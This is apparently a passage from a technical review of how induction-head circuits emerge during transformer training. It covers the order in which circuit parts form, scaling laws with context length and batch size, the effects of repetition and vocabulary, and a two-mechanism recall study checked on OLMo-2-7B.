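The gradient for $\beta$ is proportional to $\gamma$, so matching can't improve until copying has begun. Matching also requires a trace of each item at its label. Even an untrained first layer provides a weak one, because each label attends a little to everything before it, including its own item. Later positions divide their attention among more vectors, so an item's trace is strongest at its own label. The strength of this trace is only about $1/(2N)$, and the benefit of slightly better second-layer attention is also of order $1/N$. Once $\gamma$ is near 1, $\beta$ therefore grows at a rate of about $1/(2N^2)$, which makes the total time quadratic in the number of pairs.

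Attention to the previous item comes last because its growth depends on that of $\beta$:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\,(1-w)\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

A sharper trace doesn't help unless the second layer uses it, so $\alpha$ must grow more slowly than $\beta$ while $\beta$ is below 1. As $\beta$ increases, the gradient on $\alpha$ gets stronger and the first layer catches up quickly.

### Which part can start alone

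*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this last-layer-first order in a model that also had to memorise common character pairs. In its training sequences, most characters follow one another as often as they do in Shakespeare, but each of a few "trigger" characters is always followed by a character chosen for that sequence alone. The model can memorise the general character pairs, or global bigrams, but needs an induction circuit to predict what follows a trigger. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a standard two-layer transformer correctly predicted the character after a repeated trigger over 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for a one-layer model.

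To follow the parts separately, the researchers fixed the embeddings and most value and output matrices at random values. The weights left to train for the induction circuit were one attention matrix in each layer and the second layer's output matrix. They treated each of these as an associative memory, a sum of terms

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

where the number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between input $u_i$ and output $v_j$. Long random vectors are almost at right angles, so multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ mostly returns the outputs linked to it. The researchers could then measure how often each matrix returned the right partner.

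They removed the part of the network meant for global bigrams and froze different matrices for the first 300 updates. Neither attention matrix learned anything while the output matrix was frozen. When both attention matrices were frozen instead, the output matrix still learned the right associations, though predictions remained poor. It can learn them from attention spread evenly over the context, because the character that should follow a repeated trigger is certain to appear there, and other characters are no more common there than usual. The second-layer attention matrix was also easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the first-layer matrix was with the second layer frozen, although training both together seemed to help.

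In their clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues supplied finished parts of the circuit. Freezing the rest of a circuit at its random initial weights instead tests which part can learn before the others work, and so which could form first when all the parts are trained together.

A theorem in the same study shows that three gradient steps can build the circuit in a simplified setting if they update the output matrix first, then second-layer attention, then first-layer attention. The theorem prescribes this order, so it doesn't show that ordinary training follows it. Joint training gives more direct evidence, since the model learned the global bigrams quickly and the output matrix improved early, but accurate in-context prediction took much longer.

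The previous-token head also formed gradually. In sequences of 256 characters, it learned to attend to the previous token from the first 64 positions much sooner than from later ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the circuit only needs the head to work at a trigger's first appearance, which usually comes early. A single emergence time for a head can hide such differences between positions.

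### The order in a language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. The model has eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters. They saved a checkpoint every ten updates, far more often than Olsson and colleagues did for their large models.

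They divided training into stages without first deciding which circuits to look for. For this they used the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how much freedom the weights have to change without raising the loss. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of a minimum, then for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

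where $c$ and $m$ are constants. A low $\lambda$ means that many directions are flat or nearly flat. To estimate it, the researchers let the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and recorded how much the loss rose on average. They smoothed the resulting curve over training and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. Only then did they look for what had changed in each stage.

| Updates | Tokens seen by the end | Main change |
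|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | 0.09 billion | The model learns bigrams, which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | 0.67 billion | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | 1.7 billion | Previous-token heads strengthen further, induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
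| 17,000 to 50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. Their exact boundaries are less certain because they depend on the smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and how flat the curve must be to count as level. The coefficient is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has not reached. But the order in which the heads developed doesn't depend on any of this, because Hoogland and colleagues measured attention separately, using random sequences. They tested how strongly each head attended to the previous token, and from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. Two first-layer heads improved on the previous-token test before two second-layer heads improved on the repetition test.

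*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied the same model and three others with different seeds. It measured how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of different kinds of token. Repeated token pairs became distinct from other patterns as the induction circuit formed. Development looked very similar in all four models, so the general sequence is unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, the measure does not show separately when each of the two kinds of head formed.

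### Weights and attention give different orders

In both the theorem and the language model, the parts of the circuit emerge one after another, but the two appear to disagree about which layer goes first. Neither study set out to test the other. Muşat and colleagues record when a parameter passes one half, while Hoogland and colleagues record how much attention a head pays to certain tokens. The theorem's own equations show how much this matters. Dividing the equation for $\alpha$ by the one for $\beta$ and integrating from zero gives

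$$e^{\alpha} - 1 + (2N-2)\,\alpha = (N-1)\,\beta^2$$

so each value of $\beta$ fixes the value of $\alpha$, and with it the attention in both layers. For 16 pairs, training passes through these points:

| Moment in training | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Last label's attention to its item | Final item's attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| $\beta$ reaches one half | 0.50 | 0.12 | 3.6% | 3.2% |
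| $\alpha$ reaches one half | 1.02 | 0.50 | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| First-layer attention reaches 50% | 2.96 | 3.40 | 50% | 12% |
| Second-layer attention reaches 50% | 4.25 | 4.84 | 81% | 50% |

Matching emerges before attention to the previous item by the theorem's definition, but the order is reversed if the same run is judged by attention, as it is in the language model. When both parameters have passed the theorem's threshold of one half, each layer's attention is still close to that of an untrained layer, and a change that small would be hard to see in Hoogland and colleagues' curves. If the threshold were 3, $\alpha$ would emerge before $\beta$. In the experiments that accompany the theorem, Muşat and colleagues lowered the threshold for both parameters to 0.1 to make the gap easier to see.

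Previous-token attention also almost has to appear before induction attention. Even with the right weights, a second-layer head can't attend strongly to the right token until the first layer has written a strong signal about the preceding token at that position. Seeing previous-token attention first therefore doesn't show that the first layer's weights started to change first.

One measurement in the language model, the composition score, is closer to the theorem's because it compares weights rather than attention. It is high when a second-layer head forms its keys from the part of the residual stream that a given first-layer head writes to. Between updates 900 and 6,500, this score began to rise for the heads that later formed the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit's foundations form before attention patterns or predictions change measurably. This fits early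 growth in the matching weights, but a high score only means that two heads use the same part of the residual stream, not that the second head matches the right tokens.

The prediction that copying comes first remains untested in this language model, because none of these scores measures copying on its own. Testing the full order would require tracking copying weights, matching weights and attention at the same checkpoints.

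### What the toy tasks leave out

Measurement may not fully explain which part forms first. In natural text, next-token training can favor a previous-token head before any induction head exists, because the head also helps predict common three-token sequences. Predicting the third token requires combining the current token with the one before it, and a first-layer head can send information about the earlier token straight to the output.

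Neither toy task offers this reward. Muşat and colleagues use random vectors and score only the last prediction, so attending to the previous item helps only through the second layer. Bietti and colleagues took only the frequencies of character pairs from real text. Apart from the triggers, each character therefore depends only on the one before it, and looking further back doesn't help general prediction.

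Hoogland and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Previous-token attention rose slightly in some first-layer heads while the model was learning common sequences. A one-layer version of the model, which can't build the usual induction circuit, started to improve on the same sequences at the same point, after 900 updates. The improvement from using position and nearby tokens therefore doesn't depend on an induction head.

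The timing fits less well. The two previous-token heads in the induction circuit gained most of their strength after update 6,500, when the model had already made large gains on common sequences. If those sequences had been the main reason these heads formed, the heads would probably have strengthened sooner. The test may partly explain the delay because it uses random tokens. A head that attends to the previous token only within familiar sequences would score poorly on it, even if it had already partly developed into a general previous-token head.

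An experiment could separate these explanations by adding three-character patterns to Bietti and colleagues' data and leaving the triggers unchanged. If local prediction makes previous-token heads form earlier, the first-layer attention matrix should then begin to learn before the second-layer one. If it still begins later, the order in the language model is probably due more to the choice of measure.

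### Memorised pairs slow the whole circuit

Both Bietti and colleagues' model and the language model learned bigrams first, and the 2026 theory of invariant learning dynamics by Musat and colleagues explains how this can delay induction. The theory extends the 19-direction argument to a wider family of tasks, including some with fixed associations that a model can memorise. On this family, the training of a two-layer model with one head per layer stays within 28 directions. Only four grow appreciably. Three of them make up an induction circuit, and the fourth maps a token directly to its memorised partner.

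The memorised route needs a single direction, so training finds it first. After that, the loss is already near zero wherever the memorised answer is correct, and those examples no longer train the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries whose partner in the sequence differs from the memorised one. For a large vocabulary and a fully learned memorised route, the induction circuit's gradient shrinks to a fraction

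$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If a tenth of the queries are rare and the memorised partner is always right for the others, the gradient is a tenth as large. Bursty data push the other way. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times multiplies the gradient by about $b$, provided the sequence contains many more pairs than that.

Here the two strategies compete without the cooperation that Singh and colleagues found in the image task, where both strategies used the same second layer. The memorised route uses no attention, so learning it does not help the induction circuit form.

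A network can also contain both routes when its answers show only one. At the end of one training run, when a pair was missing from the context, the full network gave the memorised partner only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed everything except the memorised direction, it did so 99 per cent of the time, so the memorised route was intact but the rest of the network was overriding it. Someone who dated the parts from the network's answers alone could wrongly conclude that the part learned first had disappeared.

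### When several circuits could form

A model with more than two layers can build an induction circuit in several ways, and which part forms first may depend on which way it uses. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only network with one head per layer on a task that only in-context learning can solve. The previous-token head and the induction head could be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3.

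Each circuit has its own matching weights, with strengths $m_{12}$, $m_{13}$ and $m_{23}$, where the subscripts give the two layers the weights connect. For each seed, the researchers drew starting values for $m_{12}$ and $m_{23}$ at random between 0 and 0.6 and started every other trainable parameter at zero. After every update, they restricted the weights to the seven directions that the three circuits together use. They repeated this for several thousand seeds, then kept only one circuit at a time in each trained network to see which worked best.

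A circuit's starting strength only partly predicted whether it would win. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when $m_{23}$ started large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large $m_{12}$, which it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both $m_{12}$ and $m_{23}$ to be large, although it uses only $m_{12}$.

According to the researchers, the circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 help each other because both need a previous-token head in layer 1. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it uses the same layers for different jobs. A large $m_{23}$ might therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening a circuit that holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. Consistent with this explanation, the boundaries between winners are sharp where the circuit in layers 2 and 3 meets either of the others, and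 blurred between the other two.

The randomness here is much more controlled than what a seed normally introduces. An ordinary seed sets every initial weight and often the order of the data, and a typical transformer has many heads in each layer. Even so, two starting values were enough to determine which layer supplied the previous-token head, and their effects could not be predicted by looking at each circuit alone.

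## How context length changes when induction heads appear

Muşat and colleagues prove that, in their minimal transformer, copying emerges first, matching second and attention to the previous item third. The same theorem shows that the time until copying emerges grows in proportion to the number of item-label pairs, $N$, while the times for the other two parts, and so for the whole circuit, grow in proportion to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the induction head take about four times as long to form. In language models, doubling the length of the training sequences has a much smaller effect, and whether it counts as a delay depends on the unit used to measure training time.

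### Why distractors slow the toy models

Each extra pair takes a share of the untrained layers' attention. Matching depends on the product of two signals weakened by this dilution, so the effect is squared, while copying depends on only one such signal.

Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursty data may help because repeated items lie closer together, which shortens the effective context, but they did not test this. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied context length and repetition directly in *The emergence of sparse attention*, where they asked why attention to a few tokens among many tends to develop suddenly. In their simplest task, the model reads $L$ random vectors, each with $d$ entries, and must apply a fixed linear rule to the last one. The model learns one attention score per position and a weight matrix for the rule.

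Let $w$ measure how far the weights have aligned with the rule, and let $\Delta a$ be the last position's attention score minus that of the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1+\Delta a}{L\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{L\sqrt d}$$

The weights can start to learn because even attention gives the right vector a share of $1/L$. Attention can't improve until the weights have moved, much as matching had to wait for copying. After that, each speeds up the other. Since both rates contain $L\sqrt d$, doubling the length roughly doubles the plateau. If the relevant vector appears $R$ times in the sequence, it starts with $R$ times the attention, and the plateau shortens accordingly. The simulations fit

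$$t_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\,L^{0.99}\,R^{-0.99}\,d^{0.49}$$

almost perfectly. Repetition across sequences helps too. If one particular vector fills the relevant position in a fraction $p$ of the sequences, the model learns the rule for that vector early. This pulls attention to the right place, and the rest of the rule follows. According to the theory, a vector that recurs in half of all sequences shortens the plateau about fourfold when $d$ is 64.

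Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant vector appeared at random positions. The plateau still followed a power law, but the exponent for length was 0.80 instead of 0.99. The exponents depended on the optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task.

The researchers used associative recall as a task that calls for an induction head. The model reads key-value pairs and must return the value of a repeated key. The time to reach 5 per cent accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. The researchers suspect that the exponent is so high because two attention layers have to learn together and each contributes to it. This matches Muşat and colleagues' proof, which contains a product of two weak signals. The model was a standard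 transformer with MLPs, trained with Adam, and its exponent was still close to the quadratic bound, which suggests that the bound isn't specific to the minimal architecture.

Repeating the query's key in the context made recall emerge up to four times sooner, and making some keys more common across sequences made it emerge up to twice as soon. But too much repetition encouraged a shortcut in which the model can answer with the most frequent value in the context, which fails on test sequences without repetition.

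### Timing induction heads in text

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) measured the effect of context length in models trained on natural text. Most were GPT-2-style models with 50 million parameters and two layers of eight heads, each trained on a billion tokens of English web text. The researchers varied the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048 while keeping 16 sequences per update. They also varied the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) from 4 to 512 while keeping 1,024 tokens per sequence. They repeated some settings in models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, and included six existing Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

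To find when induction heads emerge, Aoyama and colleagues measured each head's induction attention on repeated random sequences, as Olsson and colleagues had done. They took the best head's score at every checkpoint and fitted three joined straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. They defined the emergence time as the start of the rise, where the first two lines meet, so an induction head may still be weak when it is counted as having emerged.

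Across 35 models, the number of updates before emergence followed

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying both sides by $BC$, the number of tokens per update, gives the number of tokens:

$$UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but part of this agreement arises because both counts contain the factor $BC$. A stricter test fits the law to 28 of the models and predicts the number of updates for the other seven. In five such splits, the law explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance, which is still good for a formula with three constants.

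Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never developed induction heads, and the researchers left them out of the fit. With so few tokens to attend to, a head can score well by chance, so the researchers simulated random attention to set the threshold for counting a head as an induction head. Longer training would probably not have produced any. If the law held for a batch of 16 and a context of 16, the heads would have appeared after about 9 million tokens, and these models trained on a billion.

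### Does model size matter?

Model size was not a significant predictor. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. A model ten times as large could therefore develop induction heads about a quarter sooner or a third later. The Pythia models provide most of the range in size but are a coarse test of its effect. They all used batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens, for which the law predicts that induction heads appear after roughly 400 updates. The nearest saved checkpoints are at 256, 512 and 1,000 updates, so moderate differences between the models would be hard to see. Because they share one context length, they also don't test whether context length has the same effect at billions of parameters as at 50 million.

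Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that larger models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier on average, and that some small models never learned to. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size, and recorded when the right token became the top prediction in a prompt that repeats a sequence.

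The two studies measure the timing of different events, since a head can start attending to the right place well before the model's top prediction is correct. This may not be the whole explanation, because Aoyama and colleagues also found no effect of size on recall accuracy. But they tested only one seed of each Pythia model and none of the very small models, so they could easily have missed a trend that appears only when averaging over many runs.

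### Updates, tokens and tokens per update

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the law predicts that induction heads appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 2,048 tokens per sequence, it predicts about 1,820 updates, or 60 million tokens. By this estimate, induction heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens when contexts are longer.

The researchers also trained models with three seeds at each context length. Induction heads appeared after an average of about 3,200 updates (53 million tokens) with the shorter context and 2,900 updates (94 million tokens) with the longer one. Both changes are in the direction the law predicts, but the number of updates fell by only 11 per cent instead of 35. Even this difference is uncertain, because the checkpoints at this stage were 10 million tokens apart, which is about 600 updates with the shorter context and 300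 with the longer one.

The toy bound can be converted to tokens. Muşat and colleagues measure time in gradient flow, which at a fixed learning rate is proportional to the number of updates. Doubling the number of pairs also doubles the tokens in each sequence, so a fourfold delay in updates becomes an eightfold delay in tokens.

| Effect of doubling the context | Toy bound | Law for text |
|---|---|---|
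| Updates, with the same number of sequences per update | 4 times as many | 0.65 times as many |
| Tokens, with the same number of sequences per update | 8 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
| Updates or tokens, with the same number of tokens per update | 4 times as many | 0.84 times as many |

Doubling the context while keeping the number of sequences fixed also doubles the tokens per update, so the experiment changes two things. Counting only tokens could therefore misleadingly suggest that the toy model predicts the right direction but exaggerates the size of the change. The last row halves the number of sequences when the context doubles, which keeps the tokens per update the same, so counting updates or tokens gives the same result. This is the fairest comparison for the effect of context length itself, and the predictions of the toy bound and the law still differ.

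The law's figure in that row is based partly on comparisons between trained models. For example, the researchers trained one model on 16 sequences of 256 tokens per update and another on 4 sequences of 1,024, which is 4,096 tokens either way. The law gives about 6,600 updates for the shorter context and 4,700 for the longer one. However, the advantage of longer contexts depends on the measure. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same formula to three other signs of induction, doubling the context at constant tokens per update made emergence 17 per cent earlier on one, 13 per cent earlier on another and 2 per cent later on the third. So in text, context length seems to matter little within this range when tokens per update are constant.

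Neither the number of training tokens nor the number of updates alone determines when induction heads appear. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes the heads as the result of steady accumulation. The training samples that influenced them most were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in the window where they normally emerge. The paper concludes that the phase change comes once the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. But within one run at constant batch and context sizes, tokens and updates increase in proportion, so such a run can't show which of them matters. No single token threshold fits all of Aoyama and colleagues' settings. The law gives about 19 million tokens for batches of 4 and contexts of 1,024, and more than 800 million for the Pythia settings.

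Compute may matter more than token count to someone paying for a training run. Attention takes more compute per token as sequences get longer, so training on longer sequences can take more compute even if it needs the same number of tokens. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses this trade-off in a theoretical model that can learn either an induction head or a shortcut based on position. The training data must be varied enough to rule out the shortcut, which may require longer sequences. In this analysis, the suitable mixture that needs the least compute contains many different lengths, with longer sequences proportionally more common.

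### What a longer context adds

In the toy task, a longer context adds only distractors. Each sequence has one query, one correct label and one scored prediction, however many pairs come before. In text, a model predicts every token, so doubling the context also doubles the number of predictions per sequence, and the early predictions still have only a short context. A model trained on 2,048-token sequences therefore still gets easy, short-range examples, whereas Muşat and colleagues' model always predicts from the full list.

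More predictions per update also make the gradient less noisy, which lets the model learn in fewer updates. The theorem excludes this benefit because it assumes that every update uses the whole data distribution, which leaves no noise to reduce. Dilution is then the only effect of context length, so the toy bound might describe training on text better when batches are so large that noise hardly matters.

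Some results suggest such a limit. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences lowered the average number of updates only from about 970 to 810, while the law implies a 40 per cent drop. With batches of 128, the largest contexts seemed to delay induction heads again. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off, after which the difficulty of finding the right token dominates. They call this explanation only plausible and do not know whether the reversal is systematic. If they are right, their law holds only until the benefits level off.

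Longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs. In the researchers' web text, about 17 per cent of the tokens in a 64-token sequence have already occurred in it, and about 7 per cent of these repeats are followed by the same token as before. At 1,024 tokens, the figures are 46 and 14 per cent. This gives an average of about 0.8 repeated pairs in a 64-token sequence and 65 in a 1,024-token sequence. Cutting the long sequence into sixteen short ones would leave only about 12.

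An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues suggests that extra predictions alone aren't enough. They trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. The model predicted every cell, and each update used the same number of tokens whatever the row length. Learning still went from smooth to abrupt as rows got longer. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress unless the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, and then it learned almost at once. The experiment separates context length from the amount of data per update, though it is not an induction task. Extra length does much more harm here than in text, possibly because a longer row moves every relevant cell further away, while a longer text keeps its nearby repeats and adds distant ones.

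### Limits of the fitted law

The law has no term for the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate for all their own models and raised the rate gradually to that peak over the first 10 million tokens, or 1 per cent of training. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens per update, this warm-up lasts nearly 10,000 updates, about half the time until induction heads appear. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, it lasts about 600. The longer warm-up may therefore be part of the reason induction heads take more updates to appear at short contexts.

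The law also fails for at least one language model outside the fit. Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a two-layer model into stages, using about 100,000 tokens per update. At that batch size, the law predicts that induction heads form after 1,200 to 2,900 updates for any context length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The model's induction heads formed between updates 8,500 and 17,000. The model was much smaller than any in the fit, and its data and training settings also differed, so it's hard to say which difference matters. But the result shows that the constant $e^{13.26}$ is not universal, even if the exponents apply more widely.

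### Repetition affects strength more than timing

Longer contexts bring more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. To separate the two effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected sequences to vary the share containing a repeated pair from 30 to 100 per cent. At 30 per cent, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the heads develop faster and end up stronger, but had no significant effect on when they started to form. The researchers conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when the heads start to form, and that repetition determines how fast they then develop.

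This seems to conflict with the results from the synthetic recall task, where repetition made the circuit emerge up to four times sooner. But the two studies again time different events, and a steeper rise makes a model reach a given accuracy sooner even if the rise starts at the same time. The experiment on text also had only seven settings. The correlation between repetition and emergence time was −0.64, which suggests that repetition leads to earlier emergence but could easily be chance.

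The next experiment varied two properties of repetition. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and *reliability* is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat", three of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. Only one repeat, the last "the", has the same successor as an earlier occurrence, so the reliability is 1/3. The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, imposed chosen values of both properties on the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models. The boundary between models with and without strong induction heads was close to

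$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Induction heads require a reliability of about 0.2 at a frequency of 0.5, and almost 0.9 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.5 produced induction heads, but a frequency of 0.5 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, although both give the same number of repeated pairs. When a token often returns with different successors, copying an earlier successor does little to improve the model's predictions.

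The numbers from this experiment do not apply directly to natural text. No model in the experiment developed induction heads at a reliability of 0.1, yet models trained on real 64-token sequences did so at an average of about 0.07. Reliability varies a great deal between real sequences, so the average probably obscures the highly reliable ones that lead to induction heads. For example, a name or technical term may be followed by the same token every time it appears. The generated text applied the same rates to all tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is realistic.

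A third experiment used text generated from entirely artificial rules. When the next token didn't depend on the current one, no head learned the usual attention pattern even at the highest rates of repetition, although other measures showed partial induction behaviour. Close to the boundary, heads formed only when the tokens fell into categories and had very uneven frequencies, as words do.

Stronger induction heads are not necessarily more useful. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short random sequences, each followed by an exact copy, to the natural training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. With the same amount of compute, this increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from a few examples. Removing the strongest induction heads harmed that ability most in the models trained only on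 natural text. The study compared heads at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the copies made the heads appear sooner.

### The vocabulary prediction remains untested

Singh and colleagues suggested that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads, and results from a second synthetic task support this. In associative recall, Zucchet and colleagues found that emergence time grows as the number of distinct tokens to the power 0.79, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies emergence time by about 1.7. No one appears to have tested this by training language models that differ only in vocabulary size. Aoyama and colleagues expect an effect, but they used the same 50,257-token vocabulary for all the models they trained on natural text.

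Repetition also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. In a comparison of three tokenizers on 64-token sequences of web text, reliability was 9.5 per cent with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, 7.1 per cent with 50,000 and 5.7 per cent with 128,000. Smaller vocabularies split more words into pieces, and the pieces of a word recur together. A larger vocabulary could therefore weaken induction heads by removing repeated pairs, as well as delay them by making copying harder. It also fits more text into the same number of tokens, which may restore some of the repeats. An experiment could separate these effects, for instance by comparing vocabularies on data with matched rates of repetition.

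## Two recall mechanisms learned at different times, with a check in OLMo

Most of the toy tasks so far score a single prediction, such as the label that goes with a repeated item. When an answer is several tokens long, a model may use one mechanism to begin it and another to continue it. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found this in a small transformer, which learned to continue an answer long before it learned to begin one. They then looked for the same delay in the language model OLMo-2-7B.

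### Resuming an interrupted sequence

The training data consist of sequences of vectors with five entries each. A random orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, produces each vector from the one before, so $\mathbf x_{i+1} = U\mathbf x_i$. Every sequence has its own matrix, and six consecutive vectors are generally enough to work it out:

$$U = [\mathbf x_1 \cdots \mathbf x_5]\,[\mathbf x_0 \cdots \mathbf x_4]^{-1}$$

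The model reads pieces of several sequences in turn, each with an opening label before it and a closing label after it. When a sequence returns, it has the same labels and continues from where it stopped. Daniels and colleagues reassigned the labels at random for every training example, so the model has to learn from context which label belongs to which sequence.

In the test, the model sees ten vectors from each of up to 19 sequences. It then sees the opening label of one of them again and must predict that sequence's next ten vectors. Copying doesn't help, because the next vector has not appeared before. For the first vector, the label is the only clue to which sequence is resuming. From the second vector on, the model has another clue. If sequence $k$ stopped at $\mathbf x_9^{(k)}$, the model can look for the sequence that satisfies

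$$\mathbf x_{10} = U_k\,\mathbf x_9^{(k)}$$

and predict $U_k\mathbf x_{10}$ without using the label at all.

The main model has 12 layers and 2.4 million parameters. With five sequences in the context, its error on the first vector stayed high until about 25 million training examples and then fell sharply. With only one sequence, the fall began at about 15 million. Errors on the second and later vectors had started to fall well before either point. Even with only one sequence to resume, the model has to distinguish an old label from a new one, because a new label means a new sequence, whose first vector is unpredictable.

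The researchers also trained models with between 0.2 and 10.7 million parameters. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each skill emerged at nearly the same held-out loss in models of every size. The second vector began to improve at a loss slightly above 0.1 and the first at about 0.065, although the smallest model was a little early on one test. For this task, held-out loss predicts emergence better than the number of examples does.

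### Tests with misleading labels

Daniels and colleagues changed the test sequences in four ways to find out which clue the model uses. A model that always predicted zero would get an error of about 1.

| Change to the test | First vector after the label | Later vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The label belongs to a different sequence in the context | Error rises sharply at the point in training where it would normally fall | Almost unaffected |
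| All the sequences reach the same vector at the moment one resumes | Learned at the usual time | Error on the second vector is near 1 instead of about 0.01 |
| The label is new, but an old sequence resumes | Error stays near 1 | Normal until about 30 million examples, then suddenly worse |
| The label is old, but a new sequence follows | Follows the misleading label | Same as with a correct label |

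The first two tests are the most informative. A wrong label misleads the model's prediction of the first vector but hardly affects its prediction of the second. When the first vector could belong to any of the sequences, the label still identifies the right one, but the model can't use it to predict the second vector. The model also predicts the third vector less well, even though the two vectors it has seen by then identify the sequence. The mechanism that relies on observed vectors therefore works well in ordinary cases but is far from optimal.

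The third test shows that the mechanisms are not completely independent. Shortly after the model learns to recall by label, new labels start to disrupt its later predictions too, as if it had learned that a new label introduces a new sequence.

Daniels and colleagues then used edge pruning to look for separate circuits. This method switches off as many connections between components as it can while keeping performance on a task. Of the model's 32,936 connections, 200 were enough to predict the first vector with an error of 0.01, and 40 were enough to predict the second with an error of 0.02. The two sets shared no connections, and each did badly at the other's task.

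The complete lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers pruned a model from an earlier training run and used only one arrangement of five sequences. If the same sequence always resumes from the same place, a pruned network could do well without choosing between sequences. Both predictions also require the model to work out a matrix and apply it, so we would expect them to share some machinery. Pruning can miss shared machinery if the full model has several copies of it.

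### Why the label comes second

The label seems the more obvious clue to a human reader, and it works for every vector. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the mechanism based on observed vectors removes so much of the loss that little gradient remains for learning to use labels. In Singh and colleagues' image task, by contrast, the slower strategy helped in-context learning emerge by training a layer that in-context learning also used.

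Predictions directly after an opening label are rare, which may be enough to explain the delay. A training example with up to five sequences contains about 11 pieces on average, spread over 250 positions, so only about one in 21 scored predictions comes directly after an opening label. Several of those begin new sequences, which no model could predict.

The researchers always trained the two mechanisms together. A model scored only on the first vector of each piece would show how quickly recall by label develops alone. It might develop sooner, because no other mechanism would be reducing the loss, or later, because the model would get less practice at working out the matrices.

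### The first and second tokens of a translation

If language models behave like the toy model, they should learn to produce the second token of an answer, given the first, before they learn to produce the first. Daniels and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Each prompt contained two Spanish sentences marked X, each followed by its English translation marked Y, and then a third Spanish sentence followed by the marker Y. The researchers used 100 prompts per checkpoint and measured how often the model correctly predicted the first and second tokens of the reference translation.

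First-token accuracy jumped at around 50,000 updates. Second-token accuracy was higher before the jump and improved more gradually. The researchers call the gap decisive but show it only in a graph, and they don't give its size in percentage points or say when the second skill emerged. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points either way when accuracy is near 50 per cent, so only a large gap would be clear at a single checkpoint.

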